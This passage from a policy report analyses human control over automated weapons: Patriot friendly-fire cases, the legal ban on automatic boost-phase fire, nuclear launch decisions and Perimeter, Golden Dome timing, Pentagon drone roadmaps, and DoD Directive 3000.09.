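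This model counts each flight once. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units, so several could detect the same aircraft, and the board put the number of possible observations in the millions. If the error rate of one in 10,000 applied to each observation, a million observations would produce 100 false identifications of missiles. Several units would also detect each real missile, so the percentages might not change much, but there would be many more chances for a wrong shot.

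The board judged eight of Patriot's nine intercepts successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the attacking ballistic missiles killed anyone or did any damage. The three deaths do not show that deploying Patriot was a mistake. Requiring approval for every shot would have put some of that protection at risk.

### Why supervising an automatic weapon is hard

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are poorly suited to the job. When a machine does the routine work, its operators have little to do and their attention drifts. They lose track of what is in the sky, so when something odd happens they first have to work out the situation, just when they have least time to do it. They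 also get less practice at making decisions. With every correct result they come to trust the machine more, and they stop doing checks they would once have done.

Operators of automatic systems therefore need more training, since they must know the machine well enough to recognise when it is wrong. After 1991 the Army instead gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley had warned about most of this in a 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

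By 2017 Hawley had come to doubt whether any training would be adequate. He said it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automatic system reliably. In his experience, the rule that such systems stay under "positive human control" had made little difference, because nobody had clearly defined it and officials could satisfy it by putting "a warm body" at the console.

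Others blamed the equipment or the crews' training. A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Patriot, pointed to poor identification of friendly aircraft and poor awareness of the wider battle. The Defense Science Board had said these problems went beyond Patriot. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on a July 2003 Army briefing, which said officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and that some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

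The equipment explanation fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. The British board found that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented the shot at the Tornado. But if Hawley is right that the F/A-18 track was false, there was no aircraft at that position to answer a query, so even a perfect transponder on White's jet might not have helped.

The training explanation is harder to separate from Hawley's, since he also wanted better training. The two differ on whether good training would be enough. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* offers some support for the view that it would. It compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent", but Hawley's team had already found that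 the crews were badly prepared for the test, so the result fits either explanation.

### The fixes after 2003

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, sharing more information between air defence systems and giving operators more control over Patriot's main actions. The board's public summary sets no error rate that Patriot had to meet before crews could rely on automatic fire again.

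The Army did add a better version of the second look. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a control called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Launchers no longer have to stay on standby, so readying them and approving a target are separate decisions. Trainees also began to practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and to question the computer's classifications, although the Army did not lengthen their training much.

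The testing was less convincing. Hawley reports that after the 2006 trial, the request to release the new software to units took little account of the human errors the trial had exposed. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, saw a marked improvement by 2007 in how Patriot worked with other forces. But the Army had still not acted on the office's 2005 recommendation to test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the conditions in which the accidents had happened. The trial of the next software version, in 2009 and 2010, left out the phase on working with other forces, according to DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS*. The office approved departures from the original test plan because the software had changed less than expected. Its director nevertheless concluded that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

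No official seems to have publicly certified that Patriot's classification problem was solved, or said what would count as solving it. In 2017, according to Hawley, crews still made errors like those of 2003 during software tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot, 14 years after taking it from the crews.

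## Nuclear weapons and strategic missile defence: human decision required by law and policy

For nuclear weapons and one kind of missile defence, the United States has mostly required that a person decide, with no exception for test results or emergencies. Phalanx and Patriot, by contrast, have an automatic mode, which crews switched on when people seemed too slow.

### A law against building the automatic mode

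In 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles, partly from space. The best time to hit a missile is in its boost phase, while the engine is still burning, or in the post-boost phase just afterwards, before it has released all its warheads and decoys. One hit can destroy everything the missile still carries. But the boost phase lasts only a few minutes, which makes it tempting to let a computer open fire.

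Section 224 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support command systems that would let strategic defences fire on missiles early in their flight "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The section applies to strategic defences on land, at sea and in space. It doesn't cover attempts to hit a warhead later in its flight, so it didn't apply to Patriot in 2003.

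Section 224 is much stricter than the rules for ship guns. The Navy could buy Phalanx with an automatic mode and leave it off, but section 224 bars an agency from paying to develop such a mode for boost-phase defence, even if it promises never to use it. The section contains no waiver, no exception for emergencies and no performance standard that would end the ban, so only Congress can relax it.

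An important part of the wording is still loose. The human decision must come before the defences "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire", which could mean that a person approves every shot, or that an officer decides once that an attack has begun and a computer then assigns hundreds of interceptors to hundreds of missiles. The second reading would make the decision much like turning the key on an Aegis cruiser. The section also does not define how senior the officer must be.

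SDI never deployed a weapon in space, but section 224 remained law after the programme ended. In 2017 Congress told the Missile Defense Agency to develop space-based interceptors for the boost phase, if money was available, and did not change section 224. The August 2025 text of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* still listed the section with no sign of repeal, although Congress had removed two nearby missile-defence provisions in December 2024. Congress has passed another defence act since August 2025, so the section's current status is less certain.

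### Who decides on nuclear use

The American commitment on nuclear weapons themselves is a policy, not a law, so a later administration can replace it without asking Congress. Horowitz quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every step essential to "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise should cover the people who interpret warnings of an attack as well as those who carry out a launch order.

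Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons, would like officials to stop using the phrase "human in the loop" for non-nuclear weapons. He accepts it for nuclear weapons because they are uniquely destructive and because the phrase makes clear that the decision to use them belongs at the highest level.

Members of both parties tried to turn the commitment into law in 2023. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a ban in its draft defence bill for 2027, along with other rules on military AI. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the clause would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang thought the bill's rules on AI and autonomous weapons faced an uncertain path through Congress.

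The Senate clause is narrower than the 2022 policy because it covers only the final decision. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made eight days earlier, to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. A President who personally ordered a launch would comply with the clause even if software had produced the warning and the target list. A human decision of this kind did not prevent *Vincennes* from shooting down the airliner.

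### Perimeter: a condition built into a machine

The Soviet Union built a system that did contain a condition. Its designers feared that American missiles might kill the country's leaders before anyone could order retaliation. Their answer was Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. Much of the public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems and described Perimeter after the Cold War. On his account, it worked roughly as follows:

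1. In a crisis, the high command activated the system, which otherwise stayed dormant.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shocks, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checked its links to the high command. If they still worked, it went no further, because the leaders could give their own orders.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to a small duty crew in a protected bunker.
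5. If the crew decided to launch, special rockets would take off and broadcast launch orders by radio to the surviving nuclear missiles.

The machine checked the condition and people made the decision. They were in the loop only in a limited sense, because the events that gave them their authority would also have cut them off from anyone who could tell them what had happened.

Requiring two warning signs reduces the risk of a false alarm only if the signs can fail separately. Suppose that during a crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting an attack, and the links have a 1 in 100 chance of breaking for reasons other than an attack. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But one accident, such as a Soviet warhead exploding near the command centre, could set off the sensors and cut the links together. The chance of a false alarm is then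 at least as high as the chance of that accident. The Tornado's broken transponder in 2003 caused a similar problem on a much smaller scale.

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safety measure. Leaders who receive an unclear warning may feel they must launch at once or lose the ability to launch. If they trust Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to find out whether the warning is real. This is a serious argument, but it depends on frightened leaders trusting a system they could never test under realistic conditions.

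It is well established that Perimeter exists. Soviet forces tested its command rocket in 1984 and put the system on duty the following year, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it was still in service. Yarynich said that the leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, but some other former Soviet officials described a system that could launch without a crew. Outsiders can't check which account is right, or whether Russia has changed the design since.

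### Why the rule lasted

The obvious reason for keeping people in charge of nuclear launches is that a mistaken launch could kill millions, whereas Patriot's two wrong shots killed three people. Human doubt has also proved useful. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. He did so partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, a rule that a programmer might not have thought to include.

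But the stakes can't be the whole explanation, because Soviet leaders faced the same stakes and still built Perimeter. And Section 224 applies a strict rule to defensive weapons, where a mistake would usually be far less deadly than a mistaken nuclear launch.

The number of decisions also matters. A President might have to decide on nuclear use once, and a single decision doesn't overload a person the way a dozen incoming missiles can overload a ship's crew, but the President might have only minutes to make it.

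Military advantage probably explains more. The United States keeps many of its nuclear weapons on submarines that should survive a first strike, so it could retaliate hours later. Having a computer launch within a second would add a great deal of risk for very little gain. The Soviet leadership was less confident that it could wait, and it automated more of the process. This explanation fits both countries, though two is a small sample.

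It also fits section 224. Nobody had a working space-based interceptor in 1987, so the Pentagon gave up nothing it could use by obeying the law. A rule like this may last for decades without showing whether anyone would obey it if that meant giving up a working weapon.

### Golden Dome and the price of a human decision

The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) describes Golden Dome, which the Trump administration plans to build, as a shield against nuclear and conventional attacks. Another Congressional Research Service report lists $5.6 billion in a 2025 law for "space-based and boost phase intercept capabilities", the kind of defence that section 224 covers.

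By a rough calculation, every second a person spends deciding whether to fire shortens an interceptor's reach by 4 km. Suppose a missile's engine burns for 180 seconds and the sensors need 60 seconds to detect the launch and work out its path. An interceptor travelling at 4 km a second could hit any missile within about 480 km in the remaining 120 seconds, if the decision took no time.

Satellites circle the Earth and cannot hover over a launch site, so the country needs enough of them that one is always close by. The area each interceptor covers grows with the square of its reach, so the number needed falls with the square of that reach.

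| Time a person takes to decide | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors needed, compared with an instant decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 480 km | 1 |
| 10 s | 440 km | 1.2 times as many |
| 30 s | 360 km | 1.8 times as many |
| 60 s | 240 km | 4 times as many |

The calculation ignores the missile's height and the time the interceptor takes to accelerate, so the real figures would differ. But it suggests that a ten-second decision is affordable and a one-minute decision may not be. In April 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said that space-based interceptors might be too expensive even for this programme, according to Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much* (2026). Cost could therefore be as strong a reason to remove the person from the decision as the threat from the enemy.

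Some people already want to remove or reduce the human role. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argued in August 2025 that the command system must make decisions without human input (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Wald, quoted in Defense One (2025), wanted to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control and cut the team from a dozen people to two.

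Guetlein's own condition for relaxing human control depends on the situation, as the one for ship guns does. In September 2026 he said that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more and more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and think a person would not have time to approve each shot in a large attack. But they object that Guetlein's description leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take by itself, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change.

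The peacetime half of the condition is easy to defend. Suppose the sensors track 300 ordinary space launches a year and misidentify one in 1,000 as an attack. They would raise a false alarm about once every three years, and in peacetime every alarm would be false. During an attack by 300 missiles, nearly every alarm would be real, so an automatic system would make few mistakes of this kind. But people would first have to know whether an attack was under way, and boost-phase interceptors are useful only in the first three minutes or so, when there has been the least time to find out.

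Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write the firing rules in advance and rehearse them. They point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds with no person involved, under rules tested against thousands of real launches. This is a good model for preparation but a weaker one for firing, because a false siren sends people to a shelter for no reason, while a false shot could destroy another country's rocket during a crisis.

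The programme has set clearer conditions for buying interceptors than for automating their use. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes four "gates" for the competing companies: a design with tested components, a prototype, a demonstration in space, and proof that the interceptor works with the rest of Golden Dome. Guetlein said he would not ask for production money until the competition had shown that the interceptors were effective, affordable and could be built in large numbers. A bad result at any gate could stop the purchase. Nobody seems to have published similar tests for the software that would decide when to fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant found no contract award that covers the rule connecting sensors to weapons.

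The *GOLDEN DOME Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require live-fire tests twice a year and "a clear human chain of command". A chain of command identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't require that person to decide before the system fires.

Section 224, if still in force, makes no exception for an accelerating threat, so an automatic mode that could fire on rising missiles without a person's decision would be illegal to develop or use. But the government may be able to loosen control without repealing the section. Its lawyers could adopt the reading in which one officer's decision authorizes fire against the whole attack. The officer would then have a few seconds to judge whether a war had started, and would no longer judge each missile.

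## American plans for unmanned weapons, 2007 to 2018: conditions set for later

Between 2007 and 2018, the Pentagon set out its plans for drones and other unmanned vehicles in five roadmaps, each looking about 25 years ahead. It planned for machines that would need less and less human control, and mostly put off deciding when they might fire by themselves. This was nearly the opposite of Section 224, which banned one kind of automatic weapon before anyone could build it. The Air Force also published two plans of its own. In the first, from 2009, it stated a condition for letting a machine make lethal decisions.

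Unmanned weapons are not necessarily autonomous. The Predator, the best-known American drone of the period, had nobody on board, but a crew on the ground flew it and chose its targets.

### Who decides to fire

The Department of Defense already sought greater autonomy in its *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, partly to reduce the need for operators and radio bandwidth. The roadmap's section on autonomy doesn't mention lethal decisions. One of the department's six goals was "positive control measures" for unmanned systems and their weapons, but the steps listed under that goal concern only standard system designs.

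The department estimated, in a passage on computing, that software able to recognise targets in natural conditions was at least a decade away. Such software could send a short text report instead of video, and the rules of engagement would "have to evolve" to allow people to trust the report. The department didn't explain what would have to be shown about the software first.

In its *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, the Department of Defense expected people to keep making the decision to fire for a long time. It thought full automation was unlikely until concerns about the law, the rules of engagement and safety had been examined and resolved. Testers can measure safety, but the department set no standard for it.

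In 2011 the Department of Defense wanted more autonomy in unmanned systems to reduce manpower, while staying "mindful of" cost, technology, policy and public opinion. It expected people to keep control over the use of force for the foreseeable future. This gave a vague time frame but no condition for relaxing that control.

According to Galdorisi (2021), in *Rise of Autonomous Vehicles Impact on Maritime Ops*, the 2013 roadmap anticipated "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" in the unmanned part of the force. That sentence states no condition for the reduction. The planners may have seen no need for one because a binding 2012 directive already covered autonomous weapons.

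The last of the five roadmaps covers 2017 to 2042, but the Pentagon issued it only in August 2018, according to USNI News' *Pentagon Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap 2017-2042* (2018). The department stated in the roadmap that it had no weapon able to search for, select and engage targets without an operator's input. This seems to conflict with the existence of the Phalanx gun, unless switching it to automatic counts as input. Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) notes that the department did not rule out letting systems decide to use force without people in the future.

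A chart in the same roadmap places an assessment of lethal autonomous weapons in the near term. For 2029 to 2042 it lists an armed robotic "wingman" with the note "Human decision to engage", according to C4ISRNET's *New military drone roadmap ambivalent on killer robots* (2018). So in 2018 the Pentagon's most distant published goal for an armed drone still left the decision to engage to a person. The Pentagon's wording on human control had shifted back and forth over eleven years, but it never set a test that a weapon could pass or fail.

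### The Air Force's legal and ethical questions

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) contains the clearest condition. The Air Force expected computers to become so fast that by 2047 a drone could go from observing to acting in "micro or nano-seconds". People would move from in the loop, making decisions, to on the loop, supervising them. But letting a machine make lethal decisions was "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions".

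The plan lists four of these questions:

1. Is it appropriate for machines to have this ability at all?
2. In what circumstances should commanders use it?
3. Who is responsible for mistakes?
4. What limits should apply to the machine's autonomy?

These are sensible questions that no test flight could answer. The Air Force wanted to deal with them early, for the good reason that development might otherwise "take its own path" instead of being guided by the answers. It therefore called for ethical discussions and policy decisions "in the near term", which it defined in its charts as the 2009 and 2010 financial years.

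The Flight Plan does not name anyone to lead those discussions, though it usually gives a responsible office and a deadline for other tasks.

| Task | Responsible office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a policy on flying drones in civil airspace | Air Staff operations office | July–September 2009 |
| Demonstrate automatic take-off and landing for the Reaper drone | Air Force Materiel Command | July–September 2010 |
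| Set up two squadrons of small drones | Air Force Special Operations Command | Financial year 2010 |
| Resolve the legal and ethical questions about lethal decisions | None named | "Near term" |

The Air Force could have asked someone to draft answers to the four questions for political leaders to accept or reject, even though it had no power to set deadlines for those leaders. It had no power over civil airspace either, but it still told one of its offices to draft a proposal by a certain date. It also named an office to work out what drones might do in nuclear missions.

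The charts are also hard to reconcile with the call for early decisions. A policy item labelled "Autonomy" seems to appear only on the chart for 2025 to 2047, when the Air Force expected drones to engage targets automatically.

Some evidence suggests that the Air Force took the condition seriously. It wanted to keep crewed aircraft able to threaten strategic targets in case it lacked reliable radio links or "the political will to use autonomous strikes".

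The safeguard it proposed, that people could override the machine or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously", is less convincing. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, and a drone that took a microsecond over each decision could make 250,000 decisions in that time. The override might end an attack that was going wrong, but it couldn't prevent a particular wrong shot.

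The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), which replaced the 2009 Flight Plan, states that technology could in future allow machines to select and attack targets independently. It adds that the Air Force and the Pentagon "must first address the legal, moral, and ethical concerns" and consider minimum safeguards. Addressing concerns is a weaker condition than resolving them, since discussion alone could satisfy it. The Air Force evidently did not think that the 2012 directive, by then more than a year old, had settled everything.

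The 2018 roadmap doesn't seem to have settled the matter, since it still planned an assessment. The Flight Plan's "near term" had ended almost eight years earlier.

### The condition for avoiding collisions

The Air Force knew how to describe a measurable condition, because it faced one in civil airspace. American rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Drones could not meet this requirement, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept them out of much of the country's airspace. According to the Flight Plan, 91% of the drone missions expected in the United States after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would need to cross airspace closed to them.

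The Air Force found that nobody had defined how far away a drone must detect another aircraft, how wide its field of view must be, how often it must scan the sky or what level of risk was acceptable. It expected several years of modelling, prototypes and tests, followed by certified equipment and new FAA rules.

Unlike the condition on lethal decisions, this one had an outside judge and gave the Air Force a reason to pay for tests. The FAA would assess the evidence and could refuse access to airspace that the Air Force badly wanted to use. The FAA exists to protect airline passengers, whom a collision would endanger, but no similar regulator protects people whom a drone might attack by mistake in a foreign war.

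The *RPA Vector* sets another checkable condition, for letting one crew control several drones at once. In the near term, this required a high level of autonomy, no lethal effects, immobile targets and an area without serious enemy defences. An inspector could check each requirement against a mission's orders. The Air Force was therefore much more precise about relaxing control over surveillance, where a mistake might mean missing something on a video feed, than about relaxing it over killing.

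### Numbers for adoption, none for wrong attacks

In 2000, Congress set a goal that a third of the aircraft in the "deep strike" force, which attacks far inside enemy territory, would be unmanned by 2010. It also set a goal that a third of the ground combat vehicles in the Army's Future Combat Systems programme would be unmanned by 2015. The Department of Defense repeated both goals in 2007 and presented its roadmap as a way to reach them.

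The department cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, so the Army could not meet the second goal in that form. The Air Force probably missed the first goal as well. It wrote in 2014 that its larger drones had not routinely operated in contested airspace, where deep strikes happen.

A remotely flown bomber would count towards these targets, so they did not require anyone to relax human control. But they created pressure to relax it, because more drones need more crews and satellite capacity unless the aircraft do more on their own. In the Flight Plan, the Air Force estimated that 50 continuous Predator and Reaper patrols would cost about $25 million a year in commercial satellite links. It hoped to cut the crews needed for flights to and from the target area by up to 40%, partly by having one pilot handle as many as four aircraft.

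No comparable figure seems to exist for the share of attacks that may hit the wrong target. The 2007 roadmap includes accident rates for unmanned aircraft, but these cover events such as crashes and do not measure how often an aircraft attacks the wrong people.

The Flight Plan comes closest to setting a performance condition when it requires drones to reach "a level of trust approaching that of humans" who carry out the same missions. This could have become a measurable standard. If crews chose the wrong target in one attack out of 200, a drone would need about 600 independent, realistic trials without a wrong choice to show, by the rule of three, that it was no worse. Testers could have begun by running targeting software alongside real crews, without letting it fire, and recording when the two disagreed. But they would first have needed to know how often crews were wrong, and the Air Force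 gave no such figure.

Trust is also the wrong thing to measure by itself, since Patriot's crews had trusted their machine too much.

In 2012, the Defense Science Board found that commanders and operators doubted that autonomous functions would work as intended in every situation. It wanted new test methods because testers struggle to list in advance every case a machine might meet in a complicated setting, and the right response to each. The board returned to trust and testing in 2016, when it was more concerned with software that learns. It thought the Pentagon's existing test methods were a poor fit for a system whose behaviour could change after testing.

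The board urged the Pentagon in both studies to make more use of autonomy, which gives its criticism of the testing more weight. The criticism was also relevant to the Air Force's plans, because the Flight Plan called for targeting systems "capable of learning".

### Can a forecast set a condition?

One reply is that a roadmap is only a forecast. Companies and laboratories can use it to see what the Pentagon may want to buy, and departing from it breaks no rule. The Pentagon's descriptions support this. An official introducing the 2013 roadmap called it "a vision and strategy" (Garamone, 2013, *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap*). Defense Daily's *New DoD Unmanned Systems Report Maps Future Interoperability, Open Architecture Efforts* quotes the 2018 roadmap as offering "overarching strategic guidance". The Air Force called its Flight Plan "a living document" and replaced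 it less than five years later.

This reply works for much of the material. The 2013 line about gradually reducing human control is a prediction, and it would be unfair to treat it as a broken or neglected promise. The reply works less well for the Flight Plan. The Secretary of the Air Force and the service's top general approved that plan in June 2009, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). Its phrase "contingent upon" states a condition, and a reader worried about armed robots would reasonably have taken it as an assurance.

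The Flight Plan's statement is best described as a condition that nobody was bound to enforce. The Air Force stated it in advance but never defined what would count as resolving the questions or who would certify the answers. A later chief of staff could have dropped it by signing a new plan. A rule that could be enforced against the Pentagon would have to be in a law or a directive.

The condition also remained untested. If the Pentagon was right when it said in 2018 that it had no drone that could choose and attack targets without an operator, then nobody had relaxed control in the way the Flight Plan described. The unanswered questions may have held the Air Force back, but the limits of the technology may have done so too. In 2007 the Pentagon had expected reliable target recognition to be at least ten years away, and until it arrived, the Air Force lost little by leaving the questions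 open.

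## The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

For part of the period its roadmaps covered, the Pentagon had a rule on autonomous weapons that was binding on everyone in the department. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the rule, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed a revised version in January 2023. The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite within 90 days.

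The directive allows autonomous weapons under a procedural condition. Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials have to approve it before development and again before fielding (putting it into operational use). Apparently, no weapon needed that approval in the directive's first ten years.

### Judgment, testing and signatures

Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon defines as those that attack only targets an operator has selected.

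According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. An officer could meet the standard by studying an area, checking the rules of engagement and launching a munition that then picks its own target. The government argued in a 2018 paper that the right level of human judgment could differ even between functions of the same weapon. The standard is so flexible that the sponsors of almost any weapon could claim to meet it.

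The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires developers to test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from an operator. If the software changes after the main operational tests, testers have to check that the critical safety features still work. For weapons that use AI, they also have to confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly.

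None of these requirements specifies an error rate. Testing must give "sufficient confidence", and how much is sufficient depends on the harm a wrong attack could do. It makes sense to demand more evidence for a weapon used near a city than for one used far out at sea, but the officials who approve the weapon also decide how much evidence is enough.

Three officials must agree before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They mainly review designs and plans, including the test plan, and consider the risk to people and objects that aren't targets and a preliminary legal review. Three officials must agree again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. By then there should be test results, trained operators,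 a completed legal review and a way to monitor changes that could make the weapon fail.

At this second review, the officials verify that testers have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability under realistic conditions. The clause doesn't require the weapon to achieve any particular result. An under secretary could refuse to sign after a bad result, and one refusal would stop the weapon, but the directive doesn't oblige anyone to refuse.

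All the signers work for the department that wants the weapon, and two of them sign both approvals. They are still more independent than an Aegis crew testing its own firing rules, because they rank above the service requesting approval. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, provides another check by approving operational test plans for major programmes and judging whether the weapons it oversees have been tested rigorously enough. Smaller programmes can fall outside its oversight.

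### A radar-hunting munition and the exemptions

A hypothetical flying munition circles over an area for up to an hour, looks for vehicles carrying a certain air-defence radar, and dives at the first one it finds. A commander sets the area and the time limit before launch, and nobody can communicate with the munition after that.

The directive has a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Its rules come down to four questions.

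1. Does the directive cover the weapon? It does, because the munition is armed and guides itself. The directive leaves out mines, cyber weapons, unarmed aircraft, unguided munitions and those an operator steers by wire or laser.
2. Can the weapon select and attack targets without an operator? Yes. The commander chose an area and a type of vehicle, but the directive does not treat a type as a selected target. A particular formation of tanks would count, and a particular model of tank would not.
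3. Does an exemption apply? No. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons used for certain kinds of defence, and devices such as jammers that do no physical damage to equipment.
4. Has the Pentagon already approved this weapon? No, because it is new. Even an approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to take it outside the original approval.

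The munition therefore needs approval twice. The officials would presumably want to know how often it misidentifies a civilian weather radar or a decoy as its target, and what it does when the hour ends.

Small changes to the design or the mission can alter the answer.

| Change to the munition | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects each radar vehicle, and the maker removes the hunting mode | No | It is now semi-autonomous |
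| A jammer replaces the explosive | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| An operator watches over a radio link and can call off the attack | Yes | It is supervised, but it is still an attacking weapon |
| An operator supervises it, and its job is to protect uncrewed aircraft from the radars | Arguably no | A 2023 exemption covers the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles |

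In the first case, removing the hunting mode matters because the exemption covers only weapons with no mode in which they are "intended" to act autonomously. If the maker left the hunting software in place and the Army promised not to use it, the munition should still need approval, since the directive requires senior review for weapons with both kinds of mode. A lawyer for the programme might answer that the Army doesn't intend to use the autonomous mode, so the munition has no mode in which it is "intended" to act autonomously. This argument could easily come up, since Just Security reports that some weapons can already work fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

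A supervised weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship is exempt only for local defence against urgent or mass attacks. The last exemption, for defending uncrewed vehicles, has neither limit. A planner could argue that destroying enemy radars defends reconnaissance drones, because the radars guide missiles at them. Officials might well reject this as too broad a reading of "defending", but the directive doesn't specify how near or how urgent the threat must be.

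A weapon exempt from senior review still needs ordinary testing, legal review and approval for purchase. The department must also record why it considers the weapon exempt, before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't specify who decides whether a weapon is exempt. A working group of officials can advise a service, but only if the service asks, so the service that wants the weapon seems to make the first judgment about whether it needs senior review.

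### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is shorter than the 2023 version but shares many of its sentences. The table lists the differences that matter most for human control.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | Give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
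| Exempt defence of bases and crewed vehicles | Local or onboard weapons, which may not select people as targets | Also networked weapons based elsewhere, against equipment only |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption | Exempt, against equipment only |
| Loss of the radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not start choosing targets | No separate rule |
| Military signer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
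| Waiver in an emergency | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

The department tightened some requirements. The 2012 version doesn't limit the area of an attack, and its list for the senior officials doesn't mention risks to non-targets or a monitoring system after fielding. "Sufficient confidence" looks weaker than "ensure" but is more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will work as expected.

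The exemptions from senior review grew in 2023, though. Under the 2012 directive, a ship's own gun could defend that ship without such review. Since 2023, a launcher on one ship can also defend another, and a weapon far from a base can defend the base. Modern air defence works this way, so the old wording may have needlessly excluded sensible designs. But a supervisor who depends on distant sensors knows less about the target. False tracks and failed data links contributed to the shootdowns by Patriot in 2003 and *Gettysburg* in 2024, even though people made some of the decisions.

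The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify. Automatic fire on a ship is usually defended on the grounds that the crew will die if a person takes too long to respond. Nobody dies when a missile hits an empty drone boat, so there is less reason to skip a review, yet only this exemption applies without a requirement of urgency. The department might reply that uncrewed vehicles will soon do much of the fighting and that an enemy could easily destroy them if they had no defences. That is a good argument for building the defences, but it doesn't explain why senior officials shouldn't review them first.

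Limiting these weapons to equipment offers less protection than it may seem to, because a truck or an aircraft is equipment even with people inside. Under both versions of the directive, a supervised weapon could destroy an occupied vehicle without senior review if the attack met the other terms of an exemption.

Dropping the rule on lost radio links probably made less difference. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review under either version. But the old sentence was plain enough that an engineer could read it and know what the drone must not do, without working through the definitions.

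In 2012, the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could request a waiver. The 2023 version lets any one of four officials request one, and the Deputy Secretary still decides. It also drops the sentence that protected the legal review from being waived. Other Pentagon directives still require legal reviews of weapons, so a waiver probably wouldn't allow a service to skip one altogether. Neither version defines an urgent need or limits how long a waiver lasts.

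### Ten years without a review

A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, and Horowitz, whose office was about to rewrite the directive, reportedly confirmed in 2022 that this was still true. Officials have said much less since. In 2023, a spokesperson declined to discuss particular weapons and told DefenseScoop only that the department was always checking which reviews its potential weapons would need.

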